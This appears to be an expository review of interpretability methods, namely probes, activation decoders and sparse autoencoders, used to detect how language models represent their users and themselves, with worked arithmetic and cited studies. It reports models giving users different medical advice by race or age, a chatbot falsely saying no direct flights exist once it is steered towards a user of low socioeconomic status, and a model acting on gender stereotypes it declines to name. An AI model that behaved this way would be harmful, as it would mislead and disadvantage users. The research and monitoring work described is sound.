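# Supervised probes and sparse autoencoder features for finding how a language model represents its user and itself

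## What does it mean for a language model to represent its user or itself?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the whole conversation so far. The conversation carries clues about the person typing, and a model that detects them may answer a child differently from a doctor. A *user model* is the information about the person that a language model holds in its internal numbers and that shapes its answers. A *self-model* is the equivalent information about the system itself, including its role, the character it is playing, its state, and what it knows. Researchers look for both mainly with supervised probes and sparse autoencoders. A supervised probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to read one chosen attribute, such as the user's age. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without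 labels, to break the internal numbers into a large set of parts, which people then search and name.

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) tested whether a model answers the same question, such as whether to see a doctor about a symptom, differently for different users. The study placed each of 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots before an identically worded question, then recorded the answers of two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen3. A doctor had checked that the right answers to the medical questions did not depend on who was asking. Llama 3 still answered Black users differently from white users on a little under half of those questions, where the significance test would flag about 5% by chance. The study used the questions on which each model was least certain, so the share is probably lower on ordinary ones.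 Older users were less often advised to see a doctor than younger users with the same symptoms.

Kearney and colleagues looked only at answers, so they could not check the natural explanation, that the model estimated who was asking and adjusted its answer. Some users may have stated their age or ethnicity outright. People from different groups may also have talked about different subjects, and a subject can affect the next answer even if the model makes no estimate of the person.

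Unequal treatment can arise even when there is no real speaker for the model to estimate. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) used a rule-based program to rewrite questions into several English dialects, then put them to Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Rufus got product questions such as "Is this jacket machine washable?" wrong 6% of the time. When the questions left out "is", as speakers of African American English and Singaporean English often do, Rufus got them wrong 69% of the time, because it searched for other products instead of answering. A failure to parse the sentence is enough to explain this.

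Controlled experiments give stronger evidence that models guess who the user is. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used simulated users built from templates, which fixed every word on the user's side. One of these users introduces himself as a man and then discusses hobbies such as clothing design, and Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, comes to treat him as a woman. All three models tested made this sort of error about gender. Models can also make such estimates on request. *Language Models Model Us* (2024), a write-up from the MATS research programme, tested GPT-3.5, now an old model, on about 300 words of a dating profile. It named the writer's gender correctly 86% of the time, but its guesses about age and sexuality were no better than quoting the population shares. Success on request doesn't show whether a model forms the same estimate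 unprompted, while it is answering a question about a symptom, and finding that out requires looking inside the model.

### Activations and directions

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list, along with the lists for earlier tokens, and adds its own result:

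$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + f_\ell\left(x^{(\ell)}, \text{earlier tokens}\right)$$

The running sum is the *residual stream*, and its value at one layer for one token is an *activation*. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, an activation consists of 5,120 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the sum for the latest token into probabilities for the next token. The layers carry information forward from earlier tokens, so the activation at the end of a user's message can reflect everything the user has written. This makes it a good place to look for a user model.

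Researchers more often look for a *direction* than for a single one of the 5,120 numbers that stands for, say, the user's age. A direction is a list of weights $v$, one for each number, which gives the score $v \cdot x = \sum_i v_i x_i$. If the score is high in conversations with teenagers and low in others, $v$ is a candidate for a "teenager" direction. A single neuron, meaning one of the numbers taken alone, is the special case where one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

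Single neurons are hard to interpret because the same neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Suppose a network has two neurons and three features, with "the user is a child" along $(1, 0)$, "the user is in Brazil" along $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and "the text is a poem" along $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The first neuron responds to all three features and has the same value, −0.5, for Brazil and for a poem, so no single label fits it. Each feature can still be read along its own direction. When only "child" is active, the score along its direction is 1 and the other two scores are −0.5.

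The features interfere with each other. If all three are active at once, their directions sum to zero and none of them can be read. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at a time. A space of 5,120 dimensions has far more room than a space of two. Only 5,120 directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows roughly exponentially with the dimension.

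### The dashboard proposal

The idea of showing these internal estimates to ordinary users comes from Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *The System Model and the User Model*. They point out that cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers because people use a machine more safely when they can see its state. Similarly, a Tesla's touchscreen shows the road as the car has detected it, which helps the driver judge how far to trust the car. Tesla's engineers designed that representation of the road, but Viégas and Wattenberg conjecture that a language model acquires comparable representations, or world models, through training alone. They also conjecture that two of these, the User Model and the System Model, matter in almost every application, and argue that a display next to the chat window should show both in real time.

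They believe the conjecture mainly because people who look for interpretable representations often find them. They point to single neurons in vision networks that respond to curves, lamps or floppy ears, and to a network trained only on transcripts of Othello games, in which researchers found a representation of the board. They also mention toy experiments suggesting that the most important features may be the easiest to find as directions, but leave open whether this carries over to large models. They call the opposing view, that a language model is a haphazard collection of statistics, "certainly plausible".

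Their best-known example comes from Portuguese, where speakers usually have to choose a gender for the person they are addressing. ChatGPT used masculine forms while helping a user pick clothes for a formal event, then switched to feminine forms when she mentioned a dress. Viégas and Wattenberg concede that any system with a long enough memory would do this from the statistics of its training text. The idea that a "gender" feature inside the network changed value is a further guess. If one did, they argue, that would be worth knowing. For example, a 53-year-old in London would want to be told that the fashion advice they were getting was meant for a teenager in Cleveland.

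They illustrate the System Model with a notorious chat in which Microsoft's Bing produced "You have not been a good user" and, a little later, "I have been a good Bing." A display might show whether the system is writing fiction or fact, or whether features related to deception are active. They avoid the word "self-model" because it suggests consciousness, which the proposal doesn't require. It requires only an internal quantity that correlates with the system's overall behaviour.

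They also note that a correct readout can be unwelcome. Some programmers would be insulted by a coding assistant's estimate of their skill, even if it was accurate. The researchers worry less about errors. The cars on a Tesla's screen sometimes jump between lanes at a stop light, which reminds the driver that the system's picture is imperfect. Similarly, a display that switched between "adult" and "child" could prompt the user to clarify.

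In 2023, Viégas and Wattenberg called their proposal "tentative and untested". They had run no user studies and had found no specific evidence of either model in a large system. When they restated the proposal in *Dashboards for AI* (2025), they could name probing and sparse autoencoders as ways to get the readings, and they had a working prototype from their own laboratory. They argued that readings of a few important dimensions would already be useful, without a full account of the network. They also suggested that these readings might one day support user controls and safety standards as well as monitoring, just as the altimeter and the artificial horizon gave pilots better control of aircraft and speedometers made speed limits workable.

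### Three claims that need different evidence

A dashboard is only worth having if its needle is connected to something. "The model represents the user's age" can mean any of the following, in rising order of strength:

1. Someone can predict the user's age from the activations.
2. The activations make more of the user's age available than the wording gives away by itself.
3. The model uses this information when it answers.

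To test prediction, researchers collect conversations with known labels, train a classifier on the activations from some of them, and measure its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information in a form the classifier can read. It gives little evidence about what the model adds to the text, because the activations are computed from the text, and a user who writes "as a retired teacher" has already revealed a good deal.

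The claim about wording needs some care. By a basic result of information theory, activations can never contain more about the user than the full conversation does. What a model can do is work out something that a crude reading of the text would miss. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, makes this measurable. He trains a second classifier on surface features alone, such as counts of words and of short strings of letters, with no language model involved. Its accuracy is the *wording floor*. With a ceiling for what the full input could support, the share of the available room that a probe fills is

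$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg applied this to published probes for whether a statement is true. Researchers had trained the probes on number comparisons and tested them on Spanish–English translations, where the probes scored 0.97. The wording classifier, trained and tested the same way, scored 0.49, which is chance. The probes' gain over the classifier is 94% of the largest gain possible with a ceiling of 1, and surface cues carried over from the training data cannot explain this gain.

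Published probes for user attributes read age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat with accuracies between 0.94 and 0.98, but the wording floor, the accuracy of a word counter on the same conversations, is 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations came from language models playing users with instructions to make the attribute show, so the text contained cues to it by design. Garg concludes that these accuracies neither establish a user model nor rule one out. This seems right, though it is easy to misread as evidence against a user model. A model could have an excellent estimate of its user, and a probe would still score no better than a word counter on data where counting words is enough. To tell whether a probe is reading such an estimate or only the wording, researchers need conversations in which the wording does not cue the attribute, or cues the wrong one.

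Showing that a model uses a representation requires an intervention, because a network can carry information that has no effect on its output. The usual intervention is *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activation, $x + Nv$, and checking whether the answers change. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the work behind the prototype, reports this test on a question about travel to Hawaii. Before steering, the chatbot offered both direct and connecting flights. When the activations were steered towards low socioeconomic status, it falsely said that no direct flights were available. A direction unrelated to the user seems unlikely to produce that particular error.

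Steering shows that a direction can change the answer at a strength the experimenter chose, but an ordinary conversation may never push the activations that far. A complementary test is to delete the direction. If answers to rich and poor users then stop differing, the model was relying on it. Experiments have also found differences between what a probe can read and what affects the model's answers. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the probes that read the attributes slightly more accurately were worse at steering the answers. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that some models did not name the user's demographic group when asked directly, even though the information was still readable from the activations.

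All three claims also apply to the self-model. If an operator instructs the model to play a pirate, a probe for "pirate" will succeed, but so would a search for the word. A readout may also detect an attribute without showing whose it is. *Language Models Model Us* distinguishes the author of any text from the user of a chatbot, and suggests that chat training creates special roles for the user and the assistant. A direction for "anxious" might track the user, the assistant or a character in a story they are writing together. High accuracy does not guarantee *binding*, the link between an attribute and the right party.

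### Where to begin

Probes look for attributes that researchers choose in advance, while sparse autoencoders learn features from the activations without labels. To train a probe, researchers collect examples labelled with an attribute and test whether the activations predict it. This gives a clear answer about that attribute only, and the answer depends on the researchers' categories. A probe with the classes "male" and "female" will assign every user to one of them, even if the model's own representation doesn't divide users that way. A sparse autoencoder may find a feature that nobody thought to look for, such as one for users who seem to be testing the system, but researchers then have to locate it among many thousands of features and name it, and the name may be wrong. Neither method alone shows whether the model uses what was found.

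## How is a probe for a chosen user attribute built, and what do its labels decide?

To build a probe, researchers first need conversations in which the user's attribute, such as age or income, is already known. For their prototype dashboard, TalkTuner, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with an assigned attribute, such as being a teenager or having a high income, and used the assignment as the label. GPT-4 then checked the labels against the text. Data from real users were scarce, as Chen (2025) explains in *What Kind of User Are You*, a poster on follow-up work with several open chatbots. Garg counts between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations for each attribute in the released data.

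### From a conversation to a percentage

The researchers run each conversation through Llama-2-Chat-13B, the model under study, and save the activation of one token. For a *reading* probe, they append an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and take the activation at its end, where the model is about to name an age. For a *control* probe, they append nothing and take the activation at the end of the user's message, where the model is about to start its reply. The control probe is closer to what a dashboard is supposed to show because it uses the state that leads to the model's ordinary answer, whereas the reading probe uses the model's answer to a question that nobody in the conversation asked.

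The probe itself is a logistic classifier. For each class $c$ it has a list of weights $\theta_c$, as long as the activation $x$, and it computes

$$p_c = \sigma(\theta_c \cdot x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The product $\theta_c \cdot x$ is a score along a direction, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1, so that a score of 0 becomes 50% and a score of 2 becomes 88%. Training adjusts the weights so that $p_c$ is high for conversations labeled $c$ and low for all others. This scheme, called one-versus-rest, uses one classifier per class, so age, which has four classes, needs four classifiers.

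Suppose that an activation had three numbers instead of 5,120, and that one user's message produced $x = (2, -1, 0.5)$. With some invented weights, the age probe would work like this:

| Class | Weights | Score | Output | Rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | (−1, 0.5, 1) | −2 | 12% | 9% |
| Adolescent | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 2 | 88% | 67% |
| Adult | (0.5, 1, −2) | −1 | 27% | 20% |
| Older adult | (−1, 1, 0) | −3 | 5% | 4% |

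The probe predicts "adolescent", the class with the highest output. The four outputs add up to 132% because training fits each classifier separately. A display with bars that add up to 100% has to divide each output by the total, which lowers "adolescent" from 88% to 67%.

A probe's output depends on how common each class was in its training data, so it can misstate the chance that a real user belongs to a class. Suppose a quarter of the training users were children, and a well-calibrated probe gives 80% for "child". The evidence in the activation has moved the odds from 1:3 to 4:1, a factor of 12. If only 2% of a chatbot's real users are children, the same evidence moves the odds from 1:49 to 12:49, a probability of about 20%. Designers who know the real mix of users can make this correction. Without it, a dashboard would overstate the probability of every class that the training data over-represent.

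Probes need to be tested on held-out conversations. With 5,120 weights and at most 4,500 conversations, a linear classifier can fit almost any set of labels perfectly, even random ones, so its accuracy on the training data is uninformative. On held-out conversations, the control probes of Chen and colleagues scored between 0.91 and 0.96, a little below the reading probes, which scored between 0.94 and 0.98. A classifier based on word counts nearly matches the reading probes.

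The weights $\theta_c$ also serve as the steering direction. If we add the "child" weights to the activation in the example, the score for "child" rises from −2 to 0.25 and the output from 12% to 56%. This arithmetic holds whatever the language model does with the altered activation, so the probe's own output can't show that steering has worked. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote 30 questions for each attribute, with answers that might depend on it, and checked how steering changed the model's answers. The control probes did better on this test, perhaps because of the position their directions were learned from. The direction that helps the model complete a sentence about the user's age may differ from the one that shapes its advice to a user of that age.

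### The categories come first

TalkTuner's probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status would not show that the model assumes the user is a lawyer or is in distress, even if that assumption strongly affected its answers. The first decision in labelling is which attributes to include, and researchers make it before they look at any activations.

The next decision is how to divide each attribute into classes. In these data, education has three (some education, high school, and college or more) and gender has two. Chen and colleagues started with a third gender class, non-binary, but removed it after finding numerous problems, including a tendency to confuse non-binary gender identity with sexual orientation. Chen left it out again in the follow-up work. A probe trained on muddled examples would probably have been least accurate for non-binary users, so there was a case for removing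 the class. But without it, the dashboard can only label a non-binary user "male" or "female", whatever the model has assumed about them.

A probe can be built to indicate when the text gives no information about the attribute. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained theirs on short introductions, some of which stated an attribute ("I am a 16-year-old") while others said only that the user had some questions. They put the second group in a separate "no information" class. One-versus-rest classifiers can give a similar signal without the extra class, since all of their outputs can be low at once. Picking the highest output, or rescaling the outputs to sum to 100%, removes that signal.

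The same study also shows that what a probe can distinguish depends on how its classes are defined. The study restored the non-binary group and dropped the middle class of socioeconomic status. Its "adult" class runs from 20 to 64, so a probe trained on these labels can't distinguish a student from someone about to retire, even if the model treats them very differently. The study found no stereotypes about non-binary people in the research literature for its topics, so it could not test whether such stereotypes mislead the models, even though it had a non-binary class.

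### The stereotypes of the synthetic users

When GPT-3.5 is prompted to play a woman with a low income, what it writes depends on the topics it associates with such women. Neplenbroek and colleagues point out that the user's attributes are present in TalkTuner's data mostly through such associations, which makes it hard to use for studying stereotyping. If the probe predicts "female" from a conversation about clothes, the model under study may represent the user as a woman, or the probe may only have learned which topics GPT-3.5 associates with women. The check by GPT-4 doesn't help much, since a second language model is likely to have the same stereotypes.

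One way to avoid this is to train the probe on plain statements and introduce stereotypes only afterwards. For *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) wrote 2,500 prompts in which users state their gender, race and class outright. Each prompt also mentions someone with different attributes, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, so that a probe that only reacts to the word "rich" gets the answer wrong. They translated a quarter of the prompts into ten other languages and added 500 prompts that disclose nothing. They trained one logistic classifier for each attribute at each layer of four models and kept the layer that worked best. In the three larger models, the probes ranked a random example of one category above a random example of the other more than 98% of the time.

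Next they gave these probes messages in which users mention only a job. For each of 50 occupations, they compared the gender probe's reading with the share of US workers in that occupation who are women. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was 0.87 for Qwen3 14B and 0.82 for GPT-OSS 20B. The class probe's readings also rose with hourly wages, though less consistently, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.70. For the gender probe, first names worked almost as well as an open statement of gender.

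Since the labels in this experiment came from explicit statements, the association between nurses and women must come from the models. OLMo 2's training text is public, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could look there for the association's origin. The share of women among the people described as doing a job in that text correlated at about 0.80 with the model's gender reading for the same job. It is still uncertain whether the probe detects a belief about the user. The examples with rich neighbours train it to separate the user's wealth from other people's, but the word "nurse" could still push any activation towards "female" even if the model has inferred nothing about the user.

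Labels from real people would avoid the role-play. Study participants can report their own attributes in a survey, which provides accurate labels, but their conversations may contain hardly any trace of those attributes. Labelling real conversations from the text alone is also error-prone. For *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three annotators checked 1,983 attributes that a language model had extracted from the conversations of 77 users, and they rejected or doubted far more of those from real conversations than of those from synthetic ones. The model sometimes mistook the content of a task for a fact about the user, and a probe trained on such labels would learn the same mistake. For example, the model credited someone with five years in marketing because that appeared in a fictional cover letter.

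### The true attribute and the assumed one

Even perfect labels describe the person, while a dashboard is supposed to show what the model assumes about the person. These differ when the model is wrong, which is when users most need the dashboard. If a model represents a 53-year-old user as a teenager, the dashboard should show "teenager", but training the probe on true ages treats that reading as an error.

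The choice of labels affects training as well as scoring. A probe trained on true labels may use anything in the activation that helps predict the attribute, including traces of the text that the model ignores when it answers. Suppose the model's assumption is wrong for one user in five. A probe that always reported that assumption would be 80% accurate on the true labels, while a probe that used the ignored traces could reach 95%. Researchers comparing accuracies would choose the second probe, and the dashboard would then wrongly indicate to most of the misjudged users that the model had assumed the right attribute.

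Asking the model what it assumes about the user isn't a reliable alternative to a probe, because a model may act on an assumption that it declines to name. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that GPT-5 refused more than 98% of requests to choose between two jobs for the user "as a man" or "as a woman". When its stored notes about the user mentioned only a sport, it made a choice, which tended to follow the gender stereotype associated with that sport.

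*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies AI systems, takes its labels from the model's behaviour instead. Its central idea is the *revealed belief*, which is what the model's answers imply it assumes about the user. After a conversation, the researchers ask the model follow-up questions whose answers depend on the attribute. If it names an office in Tokyo when asked where to renew a driving licence, they infer that it assumes the user lives in Japan, and if it recommends a dress for a friend's wedding, that the user is a woman.

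A second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges the answers. It sees the conversation and a multiple-choice question about what the assistant assumed, with "none of the above" among the options, and the researchers record the probability that it gives to each option. They repeat this over $N$ sampled answers and $m$ orderings of the options, and average:

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} P_{\text{judge}}\left(a \mid \text{answer } i,\ \text{ordering } j\right)$$

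The revealed belief is the value $a$ with the highest $p(a)$. This defines belief by the model's behavior, and Choi and colleagues say that the model's "true" internal representation may not be well defined. The definition seems acceptable for a dashboard, since users mainly want to know which assumption is shaping the answers they get.

The judge's stereotypes still enter the label, as GPT-3.5's did in TalkTuner, because the judge has to infer that a dress means a woman. A follow-up question can also create the belief it is meant to reveal. When the researchers asked the Llama models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whatever the conversation had been about.

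### Eighty attributes and a decoder

Choi and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called SynthSys to get a large amount of training data. It covers 80 attributes, from gender to how often the user exercises, and each attribute has between 3 and 20 values. Each example pairs a system prompt, which is a hidden instruction placed before the conversation, with a message from the user. The system prompt reveals the attribute, for instance by mentioning that the user exercises a few times a month. The user's message is a question whose best answer depends on that attribute, such as how many calories to eat per day.

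The researchers then kept only the examples in which the model's answers revealed the intended value and that value was more probable than it was without the system prompt. Llama, for example, answers by default as if users live in the United States, so an answer that suits an American does not show that the system prompt affected the model. This filter kept 78,964 of 399,232 examples for Llama 3.1 8B, about one in five, and about one in four for the 70B version.

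So even when the system prompt supplied the attribute, the answers usually didn't reveal the intended assumption clearly enough to pass the filter. Although some of the discarded examples were simply poor, labels taken from the system prompt alone would have counted all of them as cases where the model holds the belief. But because the filter keeps an example only if the revealed belief matches the intended value, the training data contain no cases where the model is wrong about its user. Other data are needed to test whether a readout trained on these examples still tracks the model's belief when that belief is wrong.

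Training a separate linear probe for each of 80 attributes would be cumbersome, and the probes would not cover any other attribute. Choi and colleagues instead trained a decoder, a second language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them in plain English. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced this kind of decoder in *LatentQA*. The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. Its input is a row of question marks followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" The researchers replace the decoder's internal values at the question marks with the activations they want to read, and fine-tune the decoder to answer correctly. Because the decoder is already a language model, it has some grasp of what "marital status" means before it sees any labelled examples of it.

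The decoder gets activations only from the user's message, so it can't take the simplest shortcut, which is to read the answer from the system prompt that states it. In the calorie example, the message is the same whether the user exercises daily or never, so the decoder has to rely on whatever the model carried over from the system prompt while processing the question.

In the main test of generalisation, the researchers withheld six attributes from training: gender, age group, religious affiliation, geographic region, employment status and marital status. On these, the decoder usually did at least as well as asking the model an open question about what it assumed. It did worse on a second synthetic dataset, where users describe themselves in stereotypical terms and the decoder has to name their country, occupation or religion from more than 60 options each.

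Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, later used the SynthSys data to train a more restricted decoder on 78 attributes, withholding gender and age. For each token, this decoder receives only 16 active concepts from a learned set of 32,768. With enough preliminary training on web text, it became about as accurate on the withheld attributes as a decoder that reads the full activations. The paper describes the labels as noisy, which seems fair, since they depend on another model's judgement.

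Linear probes trained on SynthSys did worse than decoders trained on the same data when the conversation format changed. Choi and colleagues see this as an argument against training a probe for every attribute, but they acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. Their probe needed a fixed-length input, so it read the last five tokens at one layer, while the decoder could read the whole message.

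### Real conversations

PRISM, which Kearney and colleagues used to study unequal answers, pairs real conversations with a survey in which the participants described themselves. It lets researchers compare a readout with both the truth and the model's revealed belief. To get the revealed belief, Choi and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write a Wikipedia-style summary box about the user and an obituary of the user, and kept the conversations in which both implied the same gender. These two tasks were the only prompts they found that did not push the answer heavily one way. They found none for the 70B model or for any other attribute, so the comparison with revealed belief covers only gender in the 8B model.

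| Readout of gender, Llama 3.1 8B | Compared with | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | True gender | 56% |
| Decoder | True gender | 61% |
| Decoder | Revealed belief | 73% |

The 61% is far below the accuracies above 90% on role-played users. The model and the method also differ, so the gap has more than one possible cause, but people chatting about their credit card debt reveal much less about their gender than a language model told to act like a woman. An accuracy of 61% is too low to justify showing users their inferred gender as a fact about themselves.

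The decoder predicts the model's assumption about the user's gender better than it predicts the user's true gender. If the 61% and the 73% come from the same conversations, the revealed belief differs from the true gender in at least 12% of them, because wherever the two agree, the decoder is either right about both or wrong about both. The decoder's higher score therefore comes from cases where the model is mistaken about the user and the decoder's output matches the mistaken belief. These cases are missing from its training data, and they are the ones a dashboard is most needed for.

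The decoder also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on PRISM with the participants' true gender as the label. Choi and colleagues consider this important because researchers who want to know what a model believes commonly train probes on the truth. The result supports their point, but the decoder differs from this probe in its architecture and the amount of text it reads, as well as in its labels. A linear probe trained on revealed beliefs is a fairer comparison for judging the value of the labels. They also trained one, but the advantage they claim is the decoder's over the probe trained on true gender.

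Two further experiments make the role of the labels harder to judge. Decoders trained without the filter read user attributes somewhat less well, which fits the idea that revealed beliefs make better labels. But the filter also removes badly written examples, so it may help partly by making the data cleaner. The researchers also trained a decoder on the original data of Pan and colleagues, whose question-and-answer labels are machine-made and not specific to users. It did about as well on PRISM as the decoder trained on SynthSys. Much of the success may therefore come from the decoder, and less from the user data than the size of the dataset suggests.

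For the 70B model, the decoder could only be scored against true gender. It was right 47% of the time, compared with 26% for asking the model an open question and 6% for asking a multiple-choice question. Answers such as "none of the above" count as wrong, so a score below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. The larger model probably declines to name a gender more often, and Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models improve. That would make readouts of activations more valuable, although 47% is still not a good score.

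### A decoder can read well and steer badly

To check whether the decoder had found what causes the model's behaviour, Choi and colleagues adjusted the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder's output changed, for example from "female" to "male". They then put the altered activations back into the model and looked at what it wrote.

A decoder that read all layers could usually shift the model's behaviour to the new value. A decoder that read only the middle layer read attributes about as well, and its own answer changed just as readily, but it shifted the model's behaviour less. Similarly, the TalkTuner probes that read attributes better were worse at steering the model. Anyone choosing a probe or decoder for a display that also lets users correct the model's assumption would have to test both how well it reads the attribute and how well it changes the model's behaviour.

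The researchers also changed the model without using the decoder. They adjusted small groups of neurons that influence which country the model assigns to a user: 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. As they turned the "France" neurons up, the model became more likely to write that the user was French, and the decoder's reading rose too, although it had not been trained on such interventions. This result is hard to explain if the decoder had only learned which words go with which nationality, because the words of the conversation stayed the same. Even the middle-layer decoder tracked the change in this test. Transluce has published the trained decoders, in versions with and without the withheld attributes, so other researchers can repeat these tests.

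### A known error rate

Despite these difficulties, labels let us measure how often a probe is wrong. If a probe gets 95% of 800 held-out conversations right, its accuracy on conversations of that kind is very likely between 93.5% and 96.5%. Labels also show which errors it makes. The operator of a homework helper might care much more about the probe mistaking a child for an adult than about the reverse. The operator can measure the two error rates separately and adjust the threshold for "child" until the balance is acceptable.

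That error rate applies only to the kind of conversation tested. The probes of Neplenbroek and colleagues identified users' attributes from their introductions with 100% accuracy in all three models. After six more rounds of conversation about neutral subjects such as bread and films, the probes for Llama 3.1 still scored above 90%, but accuracy on age for OLMo 2 had dropped to 67%. OLMo 2 may no longer have represented the user's age, or it may have represented it in a form the probe couldn't recognise. Labels that give the user's true age reveal the drop but can't distinguish between these explanations. To do that, researchers also need to examine how the model answers questions that depend on age.

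## How does a sparse autoencoder find features, and how are those about the user picked out?

Most features a sparse autoencoder learns have nothing to do with the user. Every way of picking out the few that do relies on a human guess about what to look for.

### Rebuilding an activation from a few features

The network has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f(x)$, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for a large set of open dictionaries from Google DeepMind, write the two halves as

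$$f(x) = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ has $n$ numbers, and $f(x)$ has $M$ numbers, one strength for each feature, with $M$ much larger than $n$. $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are tables of learned weights, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned offsets, and $\phi$ sets low scores to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus $b_{\text{dec}}$. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ works much like a linear probe, but is learned without labels.

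Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small on average:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. In the second, $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$ is the number of features with a strength above zero, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each. Without that penalty, a network with more features than the activation has numbers could reproduce the activation in countless ways, and its features would not have to mean anything.

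Suppose an activation has three numbers, $x = (2, 1, 0.1)$, and the dictionary has six features. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the offsets are zero, and $\phi$ sets every feature score below 0.5 to zero.

| Feature | Direction | Score | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 |
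| 4 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1.12 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.52 | 0 |
| 6 | (−0.8, 0, −0.6) | −1.66 | 0 |

The decoder adds twice the direction of feature 1 to the direction of feature 2 and gets $(2, 1, 0)$. The squared error is 0.01, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is 0.21. This is the lowest loss any combination of features gives. Switching on feature 3 as well would make the reconstruction perfect but raise the loss to 0.3. Switching off feature 2 would lower the sparsity penalty by 0.1 but raise the error to 1.01, for a loss of 1.11.

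There are other ways to keep the list short. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, penalizes the total strength of the features instead of their number. This *L1 penalty* is easier to train with, but it makes strengths come out too low. In the example, lowering feature 1 from 2 to 1.95 would reduce the penalty by 0.005 and increase the error by only 0.0025. A *top-k* rule avoids this by using no penalty. It keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The rule in the table, with a threshold that the network learns separately for each feature, is called *JumpReLU*. Google DeepMind uses it for its dictionaries.

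Nothing in the loss refers to people or meaning. A direction for "the user is a child" will appear in the dictionary only if it helps to rebuild many of the training activations with little feature activity. Researchers hope that the features a model stores in superposition are also the parts that rebuild its activations with the least activity. There may be no uniquely right set of parts, though. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, varied the penalty on activity and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no point at which one dictionary stood out. The paper presents this as some evidence against a single correct decomposition.

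### What training takes

To train a dictionary, researchers run text through the language model, save the activations at one layer and fit the autoencoder to them. This can take little compute. The 2023 paper used 5 to 50 million activations, and a run took less than an hour on one graphics processor. By contrast, the dictionary in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of OpenAI's GPT-4o, has 2.1 million features and was trained on 136 billion tokens. Only 64 features, or 0.003%, are active on any one token.

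Covering every layer of a model takes a lot of computation and storage. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of open dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models, includes one for each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. Each activation has 4,096 numbers and each dictionary has about 65,000 features, so one dictionary contains about 540 million weights and the full set contains about 19 billion. That is more than twice the size of the language model, whereas a linear probe needs 4,096 weights per class. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which announces the release that McDougall and colleagues describe, reports a total of over a trillion trained parameters and about 110 petabytes of stored data. Most researchers therefore download a finished dictionary and don't choose the text it was trained on.

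How much text a dictionary needs depends on what it is for. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, the reconstructions were only modestly worse than the reference's. They also paired each dictionary's features one to one with the reference's and counted close matches. For one type of dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of the features matched at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million.

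Two dictionaries for the same layer can thus both rebuild activations well and still contain mostly different features. More data would remove only part of this difference, because the features also vary with the random numbers that training starts from, as *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* notes. A "teenage user" feature may therefore appear in one dictionary and not in another even if the model is the same.

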